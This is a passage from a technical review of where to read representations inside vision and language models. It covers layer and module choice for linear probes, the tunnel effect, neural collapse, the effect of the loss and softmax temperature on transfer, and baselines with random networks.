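An ordinary layer profile, which follows the residual stream, misses more than half of the gain that another location would offer. In vision models, choosing the best module tended to give a larger gain than choosing the best layer, even though the search covered only eight modules and between 12 and 40 layers. In all but one language model, the choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of module.

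Reading the second normalisation at 60% depth raised the language models' average accuracy by 2.44 points, while reading the residual stream at the end of the same block raised it by only about 0.5 points. The second normalisation rescales each token's vector and multiplies each number by a factor fixed in training, which adds almost no information to the stream it copies. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore probably comes from the format of the information.

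The readout procedure makes this plausible. For the language tasks, the benchmark fits a regularised classifier to only 8 to 16 examples per label without first putting the numbers in the representation on a common scale, so the classifier can give too little weight to useful numbers that happen to be small. For the image tasks, Odonnat and colleagues rescaled every number before fitting, and the second normalisation was the best module in only 9.3% of cases. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, much of the "best layer" result for language is due to scaling.

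The best location also changed with the task and the model. The second normalisation at 60% depth beat the usual choice on 21 of the 24 language tasks, including by 10.9 points on Polish sentiment and 8.9 on Bulgarian shop reviews. The last layer of the residual stream was still better by 2.7 points for detecting Korean sarcasm and 2.2 for sorting tweets by topic. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

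The gain is considerable for engineers. Gemma 3 12B rose from 61.5% to 64.2%, almost matching the 64.4% of EmbeddingGemma, which Google derived from Gemma 3 specifically to represent text.

In vision, the activation was the best module in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, while the residual stream at the end of the block was best in 5.9%. Skean and colleagues had found a related pattern in language models when they measured how widely the token vectors spread over different directions after each step of a block. The spread fell markedly at the residual sums. They interpret the drop as filtering, which might leave less information for a readout to use.

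### Wider representations and choices made on test scores

The activation may do well in vision only because it is wider than the residual stream. In the 307-million-parameter vision transformer (ViT), the activation has 4,096 numbers and the stream has 1,024. Extra width can raise a linear readout's score even if the added numbers reflect nothing the network learned. Odonnat and colleagues check this in their appendix by reading the first feedforward layer, which is as wide as the activation. The table gives average accuracy in the last layer of the 307-million-parameter model from each family.

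| Family | Residual stream | First feedforward layer | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

The first feedforward layer did slightly worse than the narrower stream, so having more inputs does not by itself explain the gain. But this control is weaker than it looks, because the first feedforward layer only takes weighted sums of the 1,024 numbers in the second normalisation, and a linear readout could in principle compute the same results from those numbers directly. The activation applies a nonlinear function to each sum, which removes much of this redundancy.

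The paper doesn't report a stricter control, which would widen the residual stream with random weights, apply the same nonlinear function, and train a probe on the result. If performance improved as much, the gain would come from the expansion rather than from anything the network had learned to compute there. This issue doesn't arise for the language models, because their second normalisation is as wide as the residual stream.

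Odonnat and colleagues chose the best location by test accuracy, so they describe the three gains as upper bounds that no user could obtain without the test labels. A 24-layer model has 192 locations, and the highest of that many noisy scores will tend to overstate the chosen location's true accuracy.

Some of the image test sets have only 2,000 pictures, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points at 90% accuracy. The ViT's gain of 1.4 points on low-contrast images could therefore be partly luck, but luck can't explain DINOv2's gain of 8.4 points on Quickdraw, which has 34,500 test images of line drawings. Using two fixed locations avoids a separate search for each model, but the researchers chose them after seeing what worked best on these same datasets.

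### Whether the last layer is best in vision models

Skean and colleagues also tested five vision transformers and found a pattern quite different from the one in language models. In ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. Only AIM did best in the middle. It learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers concluded that this kind of training, called autoregressive, produces strong middle layers whether the data are words or images.

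Later studies disagree. According to Odonnat and colleagues, *Perception Encoder* (Bolya and colleagues, 2025) found that intermediate layers give the best representations in contrastive vision models, which are not autoregressive. These models learn to give matching inputs, such as an image and its caption, similar representations.

An earlier, smaller paper by the same group, *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), suggests a reason for the conflict. The paper points out that Skean and colleagues tested vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of those models' training data. The group therefore tested an 86-million-parameter ViT, itself trained on a larger version of ImageNet, on 11 other benchmarks. The last layers performed well on photographs of flowers but did worse than the middle layers on images with heavy speckle noise.

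When the researchers fine-tuned the network on each dataset, accuracy again rose towards the end of the network. They attribute the original decline to distribution shift. But fine-tuning also taught the network the target labels, so this comparison can't show whether the images or the categories caused the decline.

The larger survey supports their observation. On Quickdraw, intermediate layers clearly beat the last layer in all four model families, of which only AIMv2 is autoregressive. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of common objects and animals, choosing a different location in the network helped little in any family. Skean and colleagues' result can still hold for ImageNet, but it doesn't extend to vision models on unfamiliar images. Autoregressive training could still strengthen the middle layers, since none of these studies varied the training method while keeping everything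 else fixed.

The smaller study also found that the best place in the network to take representations from depends on the images. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any layer of the same 86-million-parameter network.

| Target images | Residual stream | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| Sketches | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with speckle noise | 59.8 | 63.4 |

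The activation was the best of the eight modules on seven of the 11 benchmarks, mostly those with corrupted pictures, but one of the worst on easy photographs. These readouts used only the summary token, an extra token that many vision transformers include to collect information about the whole image. The larger survey averaged the patches instead, so the two sets of accuracies are not directly comparable.

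### Larger gains on harder transfers

Odonnat and colleagues measured each image dataset's difficulty as the average error of the usual readout (last layer, residual stream) across all 15 vision models. The best-pair gain tended to be larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across the 18 datasets (1 would mean identical order). In the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, the gain was 0.1 points on flowers, 2.8 on sketches and 8.4 on Quickdraw. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells in 1,139 classes, the best location raised accuracy from 4.8% to 10.2%.

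Some of this correlation comes from how difficulty and gain are measured. DINOv2 already classified 99.6% of the flowers correctly, which left only 0.4 points to gain. The baseline score also affects both measures, since a low baseline makes a dataset count as difficult and makes the gain larger.

An experiment with corrupted pictures gives cleaner evidence. The researchers fitted readouts to ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast at three levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, the gain grew and the best layer was found earlier in the network. More room for improvement could explain the larger gain, but not the change in which layer was best.

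Gains were smaller in model families that had processed more image tokens in training. Choosing the best location cut the error by 15.7% in ViT, which processed about 0.25 trillion tokens, and by 7.6% in DINOv3, which processed 3.9 trillion. More extensive training may leave fewer kinds of image unfamiliar to a model, though the families also differ in architecture, training method and data quality. Model size made no significant difference within the vision families, but it did in language, where larger models in all three families gained more from the second normalisation at 60% depth.

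### Which layers a learned combination selects

Instead of searching for one layer, an experimenter can let the readout combine them all. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, did this with nine vision transformers on 20 datasets. The models came from three families: supervised ViT, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. From each layer, they took the summary token and the average of the patches, so a 12-layer model supplied 24 vectors. The readout then gave vector *j* the weight

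aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where kⱼ is a learned linear transformation of that vector, *d* is its length, and q is a vector that the readout learns for the task. The weights add up to 1. A linear classifier sees only the weighted combination, and several sets of weights run in parallel. Because kⱼ depends on the image, the weights can change from one photograph to the next.

This raised accuracy by an average of 5.54 points over a linear readout of the last layer's summary token. In the paper's results, averaged over the 20 datasets, the same kind of readout gained 1.84 points with only the last layer's two vectors, which leaves 3.70 points for the other layers. The table compares the versions on five datasets, and its last three columns give gains over the baseline in percentage points.

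| Target task | Baseline accuracy | Last layer, two vectors | All layers, two vectors each | Last layer, every patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 93.98 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.23 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 93.89 | 1.82 | 4.37 | 3.38 |
| Facial expressions | 59.08 | 3.61 | 10.05 | 7.74 |
| Tumour tissue | 82.04 | 2.66 | 2.85 | 5.03 |
| House-number digits | 56.06 | 7.39 | 27.25 | 30.31 |

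For cat and dog breeds, the weights were concentrated on the last layers. For satellite images and facial expressions, they shifted to intermediate layers, especially to the averaged patches there. The summary tokens of early layers received little weight on any task.

Learned weights don't reliably show where information is, as Ulanovski and colleagues' results with language models showed, but here the accuracies agree with the weights. Giving the readout the other layers raised accuracy by 6.44 points on facial expressions and 2.55 on satellite images, but by only 0.17 on pets. On tumour tissue, it added only 0.19, although a plain linear readout gained nearly 4 points from the extra layers. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that the more flexible readout overfitted.

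Averaging over patches can hide information that a layer still contains. On the house-number digits, the usual readout of the last layer was only 56.06% accurate. Adding the other layers raised accuracy by 27.25 points, but a readout that could attend to every patch of the last layer raised it by 30.31 points without using any other layer, so the information about digits was still in the individual patches. Over all 20 datasets, this readout gained 5.31 points on average, nearly as much as combining layers, although its results varied more from task to task.

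Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, explicitly select a few layers. They first fit a linear readout to each layer and choose one. They then remove from each remaining layer whatever the chosen layer can predict linearly, and pick the layer that best explains the remaining errors, with some allowance for its geometry. They repeat this until they have a fixed number of layers. Like Hewitt and colleagues' conditional measure, the selection depends on what a layer adds to the others rather than on its score alone. They argue that useful information is spread unevenly across the layers rather than simply building up towards the last ones.

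### Video and multimodal models

In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) surveyed seven models that process video, most of them together with text. They fitted classifiers to eight examples per category of human activity, and also clustered the videos and searched for them by text. In six of the seven models, an intermediate layer beat the last one on at least one classification or clustering task, but no single depth was consistently best.

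Researchers clustered videos of 101 human actions using representations from different layers of several models. Gemma 4, which generates text, did best at layer 13, where it scored 0.17 higher than at its last layer on a scale from 0 to 1. PE-AV Large, a contrastive model, did best at the first of its four video layers. Qwen3-VL-Embedding did best at its last layer, and LCO, another embedding model, did best just before the end. The researchers suggest that the best depth depends on what a model learned to produce, which fits the two embedding models, but the models also differ in architecture and data.

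The last or nearly last layers worked best for searching videos by text, even in models whose middle layers were better for classification. This may be partly because the researchers passed each layer's output through the model's own final steps, such as the projection into the space where it compares text with video. Those steps were trained on the last layer's output, which puts earlier layers at a disadvantage.

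The best text and video layers were sometimes at different depths. In X-CLIP, the best combination was the final text layer with the second-to-last video layer. On one of the two datasets, this pair scored 0.07 higher than the best pair at matching depths.

If the best depth varies this much, a way to find it without labels would be useful. Skean and colleagues found that several geometric properties of a layer were strongly associated with its task performance in a Pythia model. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues asked whether such measures could actually pick the layer. The best of them was RankMe, which estimates how many directions a representation uses. If σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of representations and pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ, then

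RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

RankMe is 4 for four equal singular values and about 1 when one is much larger than the rest. Over 21 combinations of model and task, the layer with the highest RankMe scored 1.43 points below the best layer on average, and the last layer scored 2.49 points below it. RankMe's choice was better than the last layer in eight cases, equally good in nine and worse in four. Choosing by local dimensionality, a measure of how complex the neighbourhood of each point is, did worse than always taking the last layer. These measures describe how a representation changes with depth, but there is still no reliable substitute for testing the layers on the task.

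### Naming the task, the model and the reading point

A claim about "the role of layer *k*" is incomplete without the task, the model and the reading point. In Odonnat and colleagues' survey, the last layer of the 86-million-parameter ViT averaged 61.8% from the residual stream and 55.2% from the activation. In the 307-million-parameter ViT, the activation scored higher, averaging 68.2% against 66.0% from the stream. Both networks learned the same task from the same images. Someone who read only the activation would call the last layer poor in the smaller network and good in the larger one.

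The reading point also determines which sense of a layer's "role" a score measures. The residual stream after layer 14 accumulates the output of all 14 blocks, whereas the attention output and the second feedforward layer contain only what block 14 contributes. In the vision models, the attention output and second feedforward layer were the best reading points in only 7.4% and 2.2% of cases, respectively. The advantage of middle layers in the residual stream therefore does not show that the useful features originate there.

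A readout of the block's own contribution can understate its usefulness, because the contribution may be useful only in combination with what the residual stream already holds. Comparing readouts of the stream just before and just after the block comes closer to measuring what the block adds, although any information the block removes can still hide a gain.

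## Training experiments on why later layers transfer worse

The models in the surveys differ in training method, data and architecture all at once, so comparing them can't settle why late layers often transfer worse than middle ones. To look for a cause, researchers train their own networks and change one thing at a time. They have three main explanations to test:

- compression: a network that learns to name classes discards differences between members of the same class, and some target tasks need those differences;
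- mismatch: late layers prepare whatever output the training objective rewards, and the target task requires something else;
- distribution shift: late layers respond less reliably to inputs unlike the training data, even when the task stays the same.

The specificity that Yosinski and colleagues measured at layers 6 and 7 fits both the compression and mismatch explanations. Skean and colleagues emphasise autoregressive training, which is a version of the mismatch explanation, while Odonnat and colleagues favour distribution shift as the explanation for vision transformers.

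### The extractor and the tunnel

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained three kinds of network on small colour photographs and fitted a linear readout to every layer to predict the source classes. One was VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network without a ResNet's shortcuts. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, its readouts reached 95% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7, and the remaining layers added little accuracy. The researchers call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The table gives the layer at which readouts reached two thresholds.

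| Network | Trained on | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The boundary is clear in the VGG but not in the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where moving the threshold by three percentage points moves the boundary by nine layers.

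Although readout accuracy hardly changes inside the tunnel, the representation does. Masarczyk and colleagues measured its numerical rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which a layer's output varies appreciably. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the covariance matrix of a layer's outputs, largest first, then

numerical rank = the number of σᵢ greater than 0.001 · σ₁

In the VGG's tunnel, the rank fell to about the number of source classes. Images of the same class moved closer together, and the centres of different classes moved further apart.

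The researchers then froze the networks and fitted new readouts for ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, the best layer for this task was the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy declined in later layers. With VGG-19, the decline began around layer 7 for every target dataset they tried.

Rank and transfer accuracy both fall with depth, but this doesn't mean that one causes the other. The ResNet-34 results provide somewhat better evidence, because rank and transfer accuracy both rise briefly at layer 29, and neither rise appears in ResNets without shortcuts. This makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show that low rank causes poor transfer.

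### Resetting the tunnel

The layer profile suggests that the VGG's last twelve layers contribute almost nothing. Their weights also change much less during training than those of the early layers. Masarczyk and colleagues therefore reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values, kept the other trained weights, and tested the network's own output. Accuracy fell sharply, though they don't give a figure.

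A flat layer profile therefore means only that the answer stops becoming easier to read, and is no evidence that a layer is idle. The readout at layer 7 was trained on that layer's output, while the network's own classifier was trained to use only the output of the trained tunnel. After the reset, the classifier receives different input, which it may be unable to use even if the information about the class is still there.

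Damaging any layer between the input and the output can ruin the output, even if the layer only passes information along, so the reset also doesn't show that the tunnel does an important part of the recognition. Fitting a new final classifier after the reset would help to tell whether class information was lost or only changed format.

The test comes from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019), which reset one layer at a time. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the late layers tolerated this well. But a 152-layer ResNet performed poorly when the researchers reset all its individually dispensable layers together. Masarczyk and colleagues reset the whole tunnel at once, so their result doesn't contradict the single-layer results.

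A network can also learn to do without trained weights in many of its layers. Zhang, Bengio and Singer froze most of the ResNet's blocks at their initial random weights and trained the rest. The error on CIFAR-10 was 9.17%, compared with 8.54% for the fully trained network. Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter VGGs from scratch and found that they did about as well as the original as long as they were no shorter than its extractor. The original network depends on a tunnel that the task does not require, which resembles the co-adaptation in Yosinski and colleagues' selffer networks.

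### Neural collapse with two classes

The narrowing in the tunnel resembles neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) lists its four properties. The representations of each class concentrate around their mean. The class means spread as far apart as possible. The final classifier's weights line up with those means, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. Researchers first found neural collapse in the last hidden layer and later found weaker forms in earlier layers.

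An invented example shows how collapse can harm transfer. A network learns to separate animals from vehicles, and the target task is to separate cats from dogs. Each representation has two numbers. The first separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates cats from dogs and cars from lorries. Each late layer leaves the first number unchanged and halves the second.

| Photograph | Before the late layers | After four late layers | After full collapse |
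|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (3, 0.06) | (3, 0) |
| Dog | (3, −1) | (3, −0.06) | (3, 0) |
| Car | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0.06) | (−3, 0) |
| Lorry | (−3, −1) | (−3, −0.06) | (−3, 0) |

The source task is equally easy in all three columns, so its layer profile is flat. With equal numbers of each photograph, the two variances start at 9 and 1. After four late layers, the second falls to about 0.004, less than a thousandth of 9, so the numerical rank drops from 2 to 1.

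At that point, a readout could still separate cats from dogs by giving the second number a large weight. In practice it might fail, because fitting procedures often penalise large weights and other small variations could hide the difference. After full collapse, cats and dogs have identical representations, and no readout can tell them apart. A fall in numerical rank can therefore mean that information is still present but harder to read.

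The tunnel forms earlier than neural collapse. Neural collapse, as Papyan and colleagues described it, happens late in training, after the network stops making errors on its training examples. In the VGG, the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps.

### Which choices shorten or weaken the tunnel

Masarczyk and colleagues varied the size of the network and the difficulty of the source task. Fully connected networks with 6, 8, 10 or 12 layers all started their tunnels at layer 4, so the additional layers only made the tunnel longer. Widening the layers shortened the extractor slightly in most architectures. In VGG-19, the extractor took up eight layers at a quarter of the usual width and seven at the normal or double width, but ResNet-34 showed no consistent trend.

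Networks trained on more classes generally had longer extractors. The extractor took up 9 layers in a ResNet-34 trained on three or five classes of CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same number of classes as CIFAR-10, and 17 layers in one trained on all ten classes. Among networks trained on different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and tested on CIFAR-10, those trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and started to transfer worse at earlier layers.

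All these experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested a much wider range of conditions by training 64 networks and fitting 8,604 readouts. They tested each network on eight target datasets. If aₘ is the highest target accuracy at any layer and aₚ the accuracy at the last hidden layer, they define

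performance retained = 100 · aₚ / aₘ

A network that reaches 80% accuracy at a middle layer and 60% at the last layer retains 75% of its accuracy. By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80% on average, and four had almost none. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Change | Performance retained before (%) | Performance retained after (%) |
|---|---|---|
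| Train on randomly cropped and mirrored images | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Increase a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2 | 69.4 |
| Shrink the image less in the early layers of a VGG | 64.9 | 84.4 |

The number of source classes had the largest effect on how much performance was retained. Masarczyk and colleagues had already found an effect of class count, and Harun and colleagues tested it with the training set held at 10,000 images and divided into 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images to a fixed set of 100 classes weakened it much less. This fits the compression explanation, because a network trained on more classes has to keep more distinctions.

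Higher image resolution also delayed the decline in transfer. In one comparison between identical 17-layer VGGs, the decline began at layer 9 with 32-pixel images and at layer 13 with 224-pixel images. The low-resolution network didn't reach 95% of its source accuracy until layer 14, five layers after transfer had started to decline. These two points coincided in Masarczyk and colleagues' VGG-19, but because they can differ, the layer where source accuracy levels off is an unreliable guide to where transfer starts to get worse.

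The two groups also disagree about whether the tunnel is specific to its task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each stage. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel gave 92.5% accuracy on the first five classes, compared with 92.0% for the first extractor with its own tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel compresses the same way for both tasks. But the second tunnel started from the first tunnel's weights, so some compatibility is unsurprising.

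When Harun and colleagues tried a similar swap with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy on the first set fell from 74.4% to 54.3%. The difference may come from the architecture or the larger number of classes. Either way, the claim that late layers only compress, whatever the task, doesn't hold for all networks.

Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks trained on all of ImageNet, including four vision transformers. They found weak tunnels in two ResNet-50s and none in the others. They therefore revised the hypothesis so that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can take up the entire network. However, their target datasets were mostly photographs of subjects such as birds, flowers and pets. Odonnat and colleagues found clear late declines in large vision transformers on line drawings and microscope images, so the absence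 of a tunnel on one set of target tasks doesn't guarantee its absence on others.

### Compression with the same data and labels

Adding classes or images changes the training data as well as the amount of compression. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, changed only the loss. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each, and measured how tightly the last hidden layer grouped the source classes:

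class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes / average distance overall)

Distance here depends on the angle between two representations. Class separation is near 0 when representations of images in the same class are as far apart as any others, and 1 when all representations within a class point in the same direction. The next table lists class separation for five of the losses, along with the accuracy of linear readouts on three target datasets.

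| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Car models | Cat and dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the usual loss) | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.43 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

The usual loss gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best features for most target tasks. Across the losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. The networks' representations were similar through the first two-thirds of their layers and differed consistently only in the last third. After fine-tuning, the losses again differed little in average target accuracy, which ranged from 85.1% to 86.4%.

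Different losses could affect transfer in several ways, so a more convincing test varies one number within a single loss. Softmax turns a network's final scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities, and a temperature T controls how strongly differences between the scores count:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With cosine softmax, each score depends on an angle, so it has a fixed maximum. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between scores, so each class must be aligned more tightly to reach the same loss. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and transfer accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Two networks can therefore perform equally well on the source task while one transfers much worse.

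In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with ordinary softmax and measured it across layers. They compared standard networks with networks whose final scores started smaller, which is equivalent to training at a higher temperature. For ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, starting with smaller scores increased the relative drop in transfer accuracy between the best layer and the last from 5% to 50%. It also reduced the rank of the final scores from 99 to 27, and readouts reached 99% of final source accuracy 78% of the way through the network instead of only at the end.

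They also propose a mechanism. At a high temperature, the output probabilities start out almost equal, and the network has to make its scores much larger before the loss can fall. The scores grow fastest along a few directions that successive layers all amplify. Those directions soon dominate the representation, and the others have little influence on later training.

The rank of the final scores doesn't fully explain the change in transfer. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank was 9 in both versions, but the relative drop rose from 29% to 54%. With only ten classes, the rank may be too coarse to reflect how tightly each class has collapsed.

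Harun, Gallardo and Kanan tested the opposite change by adding a term to the loss that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. This weakened neural collapse in the layers they wanted to reuse and improved transfer. Together with the temperature experiments, this result is strong evidence that compression causes at least part of the decline in transfer in image classifiers.

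### Different questions about the same images

Transfer can decline even more in the later layers of networks trained without labels. Many of these networks, such as those trained with the common method SimCLR, learn to give similar representations to two altered copies of one photograph, for example a crop and a recoloured version. Engineers usually add a few layers, called the head, during training and discard them afterwards.

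*Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) used a ResNet-50 with a three-layer head. Readouts for ImageNet classes could be about 30 percentage points less accurate at the end of the head than just before the head. When the same architecture was trained directly on the ImageNet labels, readouts were most accurate at the end of the head.

In their cleanest test, they generated pictures of three-dimensional objects, each standing on a coloured floor under a spotlight, and trained a network to predict the object's rotation. Rotation was easiest to read from the last layer, but the spotlight's position was easiest to read three to five layers earlier. Distribution shift can't explain this difference, because both readouts used the same kind of picture.

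In another experiment, they trained a network on 250 ImageNet classes. The last layer worked best for new photographs of those classes, but an earlier layer, at or near the start of the head, worked best for six other sets of 250 classes. All the photographs came from ImageNet, so differences in style or quality probably don't explain this result, although the new classes contained different objects.

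Bordes and colleagues then changed the training objective. They gave SimCLR pairs of different photographs from the same class instead of two copies of one photograph, and kept the method, architecture and images the same. Training now rewarded exactly what the target task needed. On ImageNet, the end of the head became better than the layer before it. Pairing each photograph with a similar one, which another network found without labels, also reduced the gap on several target tasks. These results are the most direct evidence for mismatch, because bringing the objective closer to the target reduced or reversed the late decline.

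Results from vision transformers suggest the same, but are less conclusive. *Growing to See* (2026) describes a large vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. After 500,000 training steps, accuracy at dividing images into labelled regions peaked around layers 16 to 18 and then fell. Errors in estimating distance were lowest around layers 17 to 20 and then rose. The model never saw a class label during training, so compression towards source labels can't be the cause. The last layers may instead be preparing to reconstruct pixels, but the experiment didn't test this because it varied how the network grew during training, not what it learned to predict.

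*Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares a masked autoencoder with a model based on DINOv2. Of five target tasks, correcting distorted images was the closest to the autoencoder's training and the furthest from the DINOv2-based model's, by the paper's measure of distance between representations. This result would be expected from a mismatch, but the paper compares only two models and does not compare their layers.

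### Changed images with the same labels

Testing distribution shift alone requires keeping the classes fixed and changing the images. Bordes and colleagues fitted readouts to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on distorted versions. The average error was 59.0% at the end of the head. It fell to 58.0% two layers earlier but rose to 63.3% just before the head.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found much larger effects when some groups were rare in the training data. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, readouts fitted to the ordinary training data were 56.0% accurate at the last hidden layer and 82.0% accurate at the best earlier layer, measured on whichever group each readout handled worst. For photographs that differed from ImageNet mainly in style, using an earlier layer raised accuracy by at most about two points.

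Uselis and Oh also fitted readouts to examples from the shifted data, which helps distinguish lost information from a badly chosen readout. The table shows results for two layers of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the proportions of groups change between training and testing.

| Data used to fit the readout | Layer 7 | Layer 8 (last hidden layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training data | 86.7 | 79.4 |
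| Shifted data | 94.0 | 93.9 |

The last hidden layer still contained nearly all the information the task needed. The readout had relied on patterns that were useful in the training data but failed on the rare groups, and using the earlier layer reduced this problem. Most transfer tests fit and score their readout on the same target dataset, which largely removes this part of the decline.

One exception was a set of handwritten digits whose colours were related to the labels differently in training and testing. An earlier ResNet layer led by 16.8 points there, even with a readout fitted to plenty of shifted data. The network had probably learned to rely on colour and discarded some information about the digits' shapes, which would make this another case of compression. Vision transformers showed much smaller differences, between −0.2 and 1.3 points on the three datasets tested.

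### How the explanations fit together

Compression doesn't always harm transfer. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the exception was classifying cat and dog breeds, where losses that separated the source classes a little more gave slightly better results. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. When they fitted new readouts for the original ImageNet classes using only 40,000 photographs, the networks with greater class separation did substantially better than the one trained with ordinary softmax. They describe such representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than the training images.

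A comparison by Masarczyk and colleagues also suggests that classes matter more than the source of the images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on several other datasets. The decline in later layers was smallest on STL-10, whose photographs come from ImageNet but which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If unfamiliar images were the main cause of the decline, sharing classes should not have helped so much.

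Compression and mismatch are therefore better treated as parts of one explanation than as rivals. The training objective determines which differences between inputs the late layers suppress, and transfer suffers when the target task depends on those differences. Networks trained on labels mostly suppress differences within a class, while networks trained on altered copies of photographs suppress whatever the alterations change, such as colour. Mismatch is the broader explanation because it also covers late-layer declines in networks trained without labels.

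Distribution shift has an effect by itself, but experiments that isolate it suggest a smaller role than Odonnat and colleagues give it. Their target datasets usually changed both the images and the categories. Their test with corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures changed only the images, but it used readouts fitted to clean ones. Refitting those readouts on corrupted pictures would show how much of the decline comes from the layers themselves.

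The evidence for compression comes almost entirely from image classifiers. None of these studies trained language models that differed only in their objective or softmax temperature, so it is less certain why the middle layers of language models often transfer best. A language model's output layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. If compression depends on the number of classes, as it does in image networks, it may explain this pattern in language models less well than the need to turn a representation back into words.

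## Comparisons with untrained networks, random labels and correlated labels

In the experiments so far, a readout could score well for reasons other than what the layer learned. The architecture may make the task easier before any training, the readout may learn the task by itself, or the labels may correlate with another property that the layer represents. Researchers control for these possibilities with untrained networks, random labels, and data in which the labeled property and the other property vary independently.

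### What random layers can do

Alain and Bengio fitted linear readouts throughout a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The readouts' error fell from 8% to 2% across the successive random layers, with the largest improvement at the first rectification, which replaces negative values with zero.

An invented example shows how random weights can help. The input is −1, 0 or 1, and the task is to tell 0 from the other two, which no single threshold on the input can do. The input passes through two rectified units with random weights of 0.7 and −0.4.

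| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

A linear readout can now solve the task by adding the two units and checking whether the sum is above 0.2. Any two weights with opposite signs would work, so the layer has made the task linearly solvable without learning anything.

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, compared random filters with trained ones on Caltech-101, using 30 training images per category. Their network had two stages of filters followed by a linear classifier. They trained either the whole network or only the classifier, leaving the filters random. The lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce the results, given here as accuracies in percent.

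| Operations after each set of filters | Random filters | Trained filters |
|---|---|---|
| Rectification, contrast normalisation, average pooling | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Rectification, average pooling | 33.7 | 59.5 |
| Average pooling only | 8.8 | 29.7 |

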